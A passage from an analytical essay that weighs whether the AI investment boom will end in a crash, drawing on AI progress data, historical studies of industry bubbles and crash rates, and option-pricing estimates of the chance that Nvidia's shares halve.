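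In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower growth than the best-known forecasts. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. But his criticism is about the rate of progress, and OpenAI's data still show substantial gains. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

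The evidence therefore counts against a stall as the cause of the sell-off. On tasks that are easy to check, progress may have accelerated while prices fell. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A newsletter is a weak source for such a large claim, but the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

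None of this shows that AI development is immune to a bust, because any effect on training would appear later. Growth in the chip supply had already slowed for other reasons. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

Better test scores also don't guarantee more revenue. GPT-6.2 Astra matched the best score on the index, but its weak reception reportedly held back OpenAI's sales.

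### How often booms end in a crash

Bubbles are common when new technologies appear. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from October 2025, cites a study of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries, 37 of which led to bubbles. But that figure is little help in judging whether investors can recognise a bubble before it bursts.

The economist Eugene Fama argued that if bubbles exist, a steep rise in prices should be followed by a predictable fall, and that nobody had found a reliable way to predict one. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this by searching US data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. Of the 40 booms they found, 21 ended in a crash, which they defined as a drop of at least 40% at some point in the following two years. Of the 15 industries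 that had risen by 150% or more, 12 crashed.

| Return over the previous two years | US industries that crashed | Industries abroad that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama was still partly right. After an industry's shares doubled, they returned about zero on average over the next two years, roughly the same as the market. Some industries kept rising, and those that crashed first gained another 30% on average. Someone who bet against a boom could therefore be right about the crash and still lose money by betting too early.

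Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when companies had sold a lot of new shares, price swings had grown, newer companies had outperformed older ones, or prices had risen especially abruptly. The large share sales by Alphabet and Anthropic in 2026 fit the first of these conditions. Sales growth did not help predict which US industries would crash, though it helped somewhat abroad. Fast-growing revenue at AI companies is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

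The sample is small, and the booms were not independent. Four of the 40, for example, were parts of the dot-com boom. Even if the 15 largest had been independent, 12 crashes out of 15 would be compatible with a true crash rate between about 55% and 93%. Richardson (2018), in slides discussing the study, questions whether its booms are really bubbles and its crashes really crashes.

By this definition, chip shares may already have crashed in 2026. On 25 November the Philadelphia index of chip shares was more than 43% below its June record. The comparison is rough, because the study used monthly returns and its own industry groups. The Nasdaq Composite was far from the threshold. A 40% drop is not necessarily a bust, because prices may recover.

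### What option prices imply

Option prices give another estimate. Todd's 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would halve within a year came from their implied volatility, which was about 60% in 2024. Implied volatility is the amount of price movement that would justify what investors pay for options. At 60%, one standard deviation of the yearly return is 0.60 on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a halving is ln 0.5, or −0.69, so it is

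−0.69 / 0.60 ≈ −1.16

standard deviations from no change. A normal distribution puts about 12% of outcomes below that point. The standard option-pricing formula also allows for interest and for the effect of volatility on average growth. With interest at 5%, it gives about 17%, so Todd's 15% is reasonable for that volatility.

Commenters on Todd's post objected that the options market implied a lower probability. One used delta, the amount an option's price changes when the share price moves by $1. Traders often treat delta as a rough estimate of the chance that an option will pay out. The commenter's estimate was about 5% for an option that paid only if Nvidia's shares fell below $450, about half their price at the time. Another commenter said Bloomberg put the implied volatility of these options at about 51%, lower than Todd's figure.

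The lower volatility reduces the estimate, but most of the gap between 5% and 15% comes from treating delta as a probability. In the standard formula, the size of this option's delta is N(−d₁), while its chance of paying out is N(−d₂), where N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Over one year, d₁ exceeds d₂ by the volatility. With volatility of 51% and interest at 5%, d₂ is about 1.20 and d₁ about 1.71, so delta is about 4% and the chance of a payout is 11%.

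These figures are for Nvidia's price at the end of the year. The chance that the price would halve at some point during the year, even if it later recovered, is roughly twice as high. But investors pay extra for protection against a crash, so option prices tend to overstate the chance of one.

Todd also suggested that crashes might be especially likely after a steep rise in a new technology's shares. A commenter asked whether options traders already knew this. Todd agreed that options prices probably reflected it, but he thought markets were least reliable when judging large booms and busts.

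Nvidia's shares could halve while other AI companies still had money. Ellen's estimates of the chance of a wider crash by August 2029 ranged from 40% to more than 80%. Some observers expect something milder. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) describes a possible soft landing, in which investors become more selective without abandoning AI, and quotes David Lebovitz of JPMorgan as saying that markets were starting to "differentiate between players, business models and financing approaches". The Australian data-centre company Firmus, for instance, pulled back from a planned share sale. If investors turn away only the weakest companies, the largest developers will keep most of their funding, and progress at the frontier will hardly slow.
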